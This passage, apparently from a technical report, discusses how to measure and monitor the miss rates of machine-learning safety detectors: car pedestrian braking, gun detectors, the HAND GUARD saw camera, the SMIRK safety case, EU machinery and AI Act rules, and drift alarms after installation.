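| Tesla Model 3, 2025 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

In the totals, the clothing appears to make no difference or to help slightly. But the Accord braked in three of five runs for ordinary clothes and in none for high-visibility ones. If clothing had no effect, all three braking runs would involve ordinary clothes one time in 12, so AAA's runs alone are weak evidence. The CR-V also failed to brake for reflective clothing, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the two Hondas may use different systems.

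The Accord avoided the mannequin in all ten daytime runs, five in each outfit. It had trouble when darkness and reflective clothing were combined, which testing each condition separately would have missed. AAA also found a large improvement since its 2019 tests, when earlier versions of the same four models hit the mannequin in all 16 night runs.

### What the field record lacks

AAA could publish results for each car because it knew how many times a mannequin had crossed the road. Operators of gun detectors rarely know how many times someone carried a visible gun past their cameras, which safety engineers call the number of demands on the monitor. A missed gun that nobody fires usually leaves no trace in the system's log. A detector that identified six firearms missed none if six people carried a visible gun past the cameras, but missed 90% if 60 did.

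A district could roughly estimate how often its software misses guns by using guns found in other ways, such as through searches and tips. For each gun, staff would check the recordings to see whether it was ever visible to a camera and, if so, whether the software flagged it. The sample would be small and biased towards people who are bad at hiding guns. It would still give a miss rate based on real cases, which none of the company statements about Antioch, Kenwood or the successful detections contains.

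Vendors' disclosures about their training data are just as incomplete. "Real footage" could mean security recordings of actual armed people or recordings of employees with toy rifles. A buyer would need to know how many different weapons, people and sites the images contain, how many are synthetic or staged, and whether any came from the sites used for testing. The buyer would also need to know when a miss rate was measured. Omnilert describes its system as continually learning from the cameras at each site, so a rate measured in September may not apply to the version running in January. Anyone publishing a figure would have to state the version, threshold and camera positions used to measure it.

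The workshop's log of near misses can avoid this gap if it includes every slip, whether or not the blade dropped. It would then include the slips the monitor missed as well as the alarms, but this depends on operators admitting to their slips.

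## Deciding what the monitor may be relied on for

The workshop has to decide how far to rely on the monitor long before the log of near misses can help much. That decision depends on what else protects a hand that the monitor fails to detect.

### Three roles

| Role | What happens after a miss | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory alarm | people are no worse off than without the alarm | people respond in time, and keep responding after false alarms |
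| Added layer beside an existing guard | the guard may still prevent the injury | the monitor catches a useful share of slips, false stops do no harm, and operators keep using the guard |
| Sole protection | the hand reaches the blade | the upper limit on the miss rate meets the requirement in every permitted condition, for the whole chain from camera to blade |

An advisory alarm does little to prevent injury from a slip, because a fast-moving hand can reach the blade before the operator reacts. The alarm could still correct a habit, such as resting a hand beside the blade.

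A monitor used alongside a guard can be useful even with a fairly high miss rate. Suppose one hand a year slides towards the blade and the guard stops 80% of them, which leaves 0.2 injuries a year. A monitor that misses 30% of the rest would reduce this to 0.06. But if the operators trust the monitor so much that they stop using the guard, the rate rises to 0.3, which is worse than with the guard alone. Someone therefore has to check regularly that the guard is in place.

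To rely on the monitor as the only protection, with an acceptable miss rate of 1%, a workshop needs at least 299 independent trials without a miss in each condition. It also needs evidence that the camera, computer and blade mechanism rarely fail. The hypothetical workshop has only 20 test hands, so it can use its monitor only in addition to other protection.

### How IFA judged HAND GUARD

Germany's accident insurers have made this decision for HAND GUARD, a camera system that the manufacturer Altendorf sells with a sliding table saw. IFA (2024), the insurers' institute for occupational safety, describes its assessment. In 2019, BGHM, the insurer for woodworking and metalworking, asked IFA to evaluate Altendorf's concept, and BGHM and IFA wrote the requirements together. By May 2022, IFA had checked the system twice, first on paper and then in a type examination, which tests a sample of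 the product.

The function tests varied skin colour, dirt on the skin, tattoos, lighting and hand position. The published list does not include gloves or boards covering the fingers. The account also omits the number of trials and the miss rate, so nobody can use it to calculate an upper limit on the miss rate.

HAND GUARD also has a start-up check that keeps the blade still unless the system detects both of the operator's hands. Anyone else working at the saw should first check manually that the system detects their hands too. The start-up check can reveal a failed camera, and perhaps a problem with an unusual glove, before the first cut. IFA notes that it shows only whether the system can recognise those hands on that day. The system does not learn during use, including from this check.

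The system passed, but IFA classed it as an assistance system, not a protective device. To class it as a protective device, IFA would have needed proof that it recognises all hands in every work situation, and the institute considers such proof impossible for machine learning. The saw therefore keeps the blade guard that its standard requires, which also protects people from wood chips and sawdust.

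Hardly any protective device could meet that criterion if it literally requires perfection. IFA itself reports that operators often adjust the guard incorrectly and that serious hand injuries keep happening despite it. But a supervisor can see whether a guard is at the right height, whereas nobody can tell by looking at a detector which glove it will miss. A maximum probability of failure per slip would be a more realistic criterion.

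### The case for using it now

The argument for HAND GUARD is that people are being injured at saws that already have guards. Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026) cites the accident insurers' association DGUV for a figure of nine reportable accidents per working day on German table and sliding table saws, or more than 2,000 a year. IFA gives BGHM's total for 2014 to 2017 as 177 accidents on table saws in trade and industry. The two figures can't be counts of the same thing, and neither source explains the difference.

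Whichever figure is right, a layer that catches most slips should prevent some injuries. The institute lets workshops use the system as long as they keep the guard, and it mentions practical experience in the field as a benefit of combining the two.

The main published test of the system's speed comes from Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute for manufacturing. According to Altendorf's *Fraunhofer IPA study on two current safety assistance systems* (2023), the researchers compared a camera system with a capacitive one, which senses human tissue a few millimetres from the blade. They moved test pieces towards the blade at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. Both systems detected the pieces and lowered the blade, but only the camera system prevented damage in every test.

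That result is plausible, because a hand moving at two metres per second covers five millimetres in 2.5 milliseconds. But the announcement doesn't give the number of tests, and it comes from the company that sells the camera system. The test is good evidence that the blade can drop in time after a detection, but much weaker evidence of how often the system misses a real hand in ordinary work.

Neither announcement gives field data, such as how many saws are in use and how many injuries have occurred on them. A manufacturer could collect this data much faster than a single workshop. Suppose similar saws without the system injure one person per 100 saw-years. If 1,000 saws with the system ran for a year without an injury, the upper limit on their injury rate would be about 0.3 per 100 saw-years. Owners would have to report every injury, and the comparison would still be imperfect because workshops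 that buy a safety system may be more careful than others.

The count should include injuries that happen while the system is off. Altendorf says operators can temporarily disable the safety function for certain applications on machines delivered since August 2025. Injuries that happen while the function is disabled show how much protection the saw gives in practice, even though they aren't detector misses.

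### Two checks that miss the same hand

If two checks each miss 1% of hands and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same hand in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of slips. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a cause that defeats both. The joint miss rate is then

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108,

or about 0.1%. Here p is the miss rate of each check and β is the share of misses with a common cause, which safety engineers call the beta factor. The joint rate is 11 times as high as for independent checks, and the common causes account for 93% of it. Adding a third check with the same weakness would hardly help, because the rate would stay at 0.1%.

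HAND GUARD uses two cameras, which helps when a board hides the hand from one camera or sawdust covers one lens. But if the workshop trained both cameras' detectors on the same 40 views of hands, and one detector mistook a yellow glove for pine, the other probably would too, because neither was trained on images of such a glove. Using two different network designs might help a little, but the same images would still be missing from their training data.

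A different kind of sensor shares fewer causes of failure with the camera. A capacitive sensor doesn't depend on the colour of the glove or the light, although a thick glove might weaken its signal. Both sensors would still rely on the same mechanism to lower the blade, so a jam would defeat both checks. The capacitive sensor also acts much later than a camera. According to Altendorf, it protects against serious injury only at slow working speeds, so it wouldn't fully back up the camera in a fast slip.

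Even a guard and a camera can fail together. An operator may raise the guard to fit a thick board under it, and the same board may hide the operator's fingers from the camera.

The workshop can't easily show that β is small. In 299 trials, a check with a miss rate of 1% would miss about three hands. Even if the second check caught all three, it could still miss up to 63% of the hands that the first check misses. The workshop should therefore claim only what it has shown by testing the two checks together. Showing a joint miss rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 independent trials in which at least one check detects the hand.

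### SMIRK's safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions, with evidence for each step. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a system that automatically brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 pieces of evidence, including requirements, data descriptions and test logs.

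When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an OOD check runs the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar, so SMIRK does not brake.

The argument goes roughly as follows:

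1. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Braking for nothing can also kill, and the driver can't counteract it.
2. The detector must therefore miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres, and make false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres.
3. These limits apply only on rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with clean sensors, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.
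4. The synthetic images cover those conditions. They come from 4,928 scenarios with eight pedestrian figures and 100 with simple shapes, such as cones. Different figures appear in the training, internal test and final verification sets.
5. Engineers who did not develop the detector verify that it meets the limits.
6. The complete system behaves correctly in simulated drives.

The verification gave these results:

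| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With OOD check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses within 50 m, share of images | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m, per image | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the OOD check, SMIRK would have exceeded its limit for false detections, but the check raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The 3.2% slightly understates the miss rate because Borg and colleagues divided by all images within 50 metres, including those without a pedestrian. Dividing only by images with a pedestrian gives 3.4%.

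The average doesn't show that all the additional misses were within 50 metres, or that 92% of them involved one figure, a male construction worker. His miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%. The training set contained no construction worker, so the check probably rejected his clothes as unfamiliar. At the saw, the second check would drop the blade when it rejected a frame, so the same weakness would cause false stops instead of misses. A safety case therefore has to state what happens after a rejection.

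The third row of the table shows why outsiders should read a safety case closely. The written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of five-frame sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements, although its rate of 2.3% is above the written limit.

In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape. The scenarios covered every pair of factor levels, but they were only 25 of 2,430 possible combinations.

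The verification set has 208,884 images but only three pedestrian figures, so it is weak evidence about people in general. Borg and colleagues also warn that simulation particularly limits the examples without pedestrians, since cones and cubes are a poor substitute for everything a camera might see beside a road. They say SMIRK must never be used in a real vehicle. They based their 7% limit loosely on earlier research, not on an acceptable number of injuries. They also assumed that a driver can brake when SMIRK doesn't, so SMIRK is an extra layer of protection.

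The workshop's own safety case could be much shorter. Its main claim would be that the monitor reduces injuries while the guard stays in use. The evidence would be the staged trials for each condition, the measured stopping time, the false-stop rate and regular checks of the guard. Someone who did not train the detector should look for conditions in which the claim fails.

### The law at the end of 2026

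European law on such monitors changed in July 2026. These are the main dates for machinery:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | the amended AI Act takes effect, and most of its high-risk duties no longer cover machinery directly |
| 20 January 2027 | the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 August 2028 | deadline for equivalent AI requirements to apply under the Machinery Regulation |

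The January date, which the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms, has not changed. From then on, an independent body must assess some safety components. According to the European Parliament, these include components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

It isn't obvious whether this rule covers a detector that stops learning before delivery, as HAND GUARD's does. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the rule depends on what a system can do as well as when it learns. The independent assessors' guidance, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), covers this category in sheet 00.513. A manufacturer should settle the question with an assessor before finishing the design. A workshop that builds a monitor for its own saw can also count as a manufacturer.

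Apart from bans, the AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties cover areas such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the duties do not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

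Calling a monitor an "assistance system" probably doesn't exempt it from these requirements. Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The exception for user assistance covers only aspects unrelated to safety. However, the product counts as high-risk only if it also needs an independent assessment, so whether the monitor has "self-evolving" behaviour matters here too.

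Trade unions object to the change. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that it leaves machinery without AI-specific duties for two years and that the replacement could be weaker. The first point needs some qualification, because the duties for AI in products were not due to apply until August 2027. The delay is therefore one year, and it also affects other regulated products. The second concern is harder to dismiss. The French organisation EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but agrees that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

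Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one of these as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. For now, manufacturers will find little official guidance on how many hands to test.

### After installation

A detector that passed its test can become less reliable as the lens gets scratched, the lamp ages or new gloves arrive. The workshop can check for this by labelling a sample of frames each week, including frames in which the monitor found nothing. Random sampling alone is an inefficient way to find misses. If one frame in 100 shows a hand near the blade and the monitor misses 1% of those, a random sample of 300 frames has only a 3% chance of including a miss.

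Frames where a box disappeared in the middle of the table or a second sensor disagreed are more useful for finding faults, but they can't give a miss rate because they are not a random sample. To estimate that rate, the workshop can continue its staged reaches with the blade removed. Ten a week would give about 500 a year, spread over many days.

A drift alarm warns when a model's error rate has risen too far. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many unlabelled images. A second model labels the unlabelled images, and the human labels correct its bias. In the simplest version,

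estimated error rate = A + B − C.

- A is the installed model's error rate on the unlabelled images, judged by the second model's labels.
- B is its error rate on the human-labelled images, judged by the human labels.
- C is its error rate on those same images, judged by the second model's labels.

If A is 4%, B is 6% and C is 5%, the estimate is 5%. The alarm goes off when a lower confidence limit on the average error rate since installation exceeds an upper limit on the original rate plus a chosen tolerance.

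Zhang and colleagues tested this on an image classifier while gradually adding noise to its pictures. Each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images. The true average error passed the permitted level at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760. With only the labelled images, the alarm came at about step 800, and a method without labels gave no alarm during the test. The guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm, here to 25%, but not the delay. For a workshop that labelled one frame each working day, a delay of 160 steps would last more than seven months.

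Averaging over the whole period also makes the alarm slow to respond to a sudden change. Suppose the error rate is 1% for 600 steps and then jumps to 5%. Even with perfect measurements, the average doesn't reach 2% until 200 steps later. When the workshop buys new gloves or moves a lamp, it should stage a test that day.

Adaptive recalibration changes the alarm threshold in response to errors. One method, adaptive conformal prediction, adjusts a working target for the miss rate after each known outcome:

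α_new = α_old + γ(α − m)

α is the required miss rate, m is 1 after a miss and 0 after a detection, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 1% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working target by 0.99 percentage points and a detection raises it by 0.01. Conformal calibration then turns the target into a threshold.

*Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) uses this method to predict safety violations by simulated self-driving vehicles. Its monitor kept a high recall when conditions changed. The method's guarantee holds under any distribution shift, but only for the long-run average, so a saw monitor could still miss many hands in the first days with a new glove. The method also needs feedback on whether each prediction was right. A vehicle can measure how close it came to an obstacle, but with a saw, usually only a person's label or an injury reveals that the monitor missed a hand.

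The workshop has too few calibration hazards for this anyway. A single miss would lower the working target from 1% to 0.01%, which needs at least 9,999 calibration hazards. With only 20, the monitor would fire on every frame. It is more practical to lower the threshold by hand after a confirmed miss, check the false-alarm rate, and raise the threshold again only after a new test.

The full retest is needed after every retraining, even one meant only to reduce false alarms, because such a change can also increase misses. Altendorf reports that a larger AI database has reduced unintentional activations in its latest version. That makes the saw easier to use, but the announcement gives no miss rate for either version.

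The retest needs fresh trials, because a version chosen on reused images may just have been lucky. The workshop can first run the new detector alongside the old one, which should keep control of the blade until the new one has passed. This shows how often the new detector would raise false alarms during real work. Staged trials in every condition then show whether it misses more hands than the old one. Since this takes weeks, retraining once or twice a year is more realistic than after every saved frame. The log should record which version was running at each near miss.
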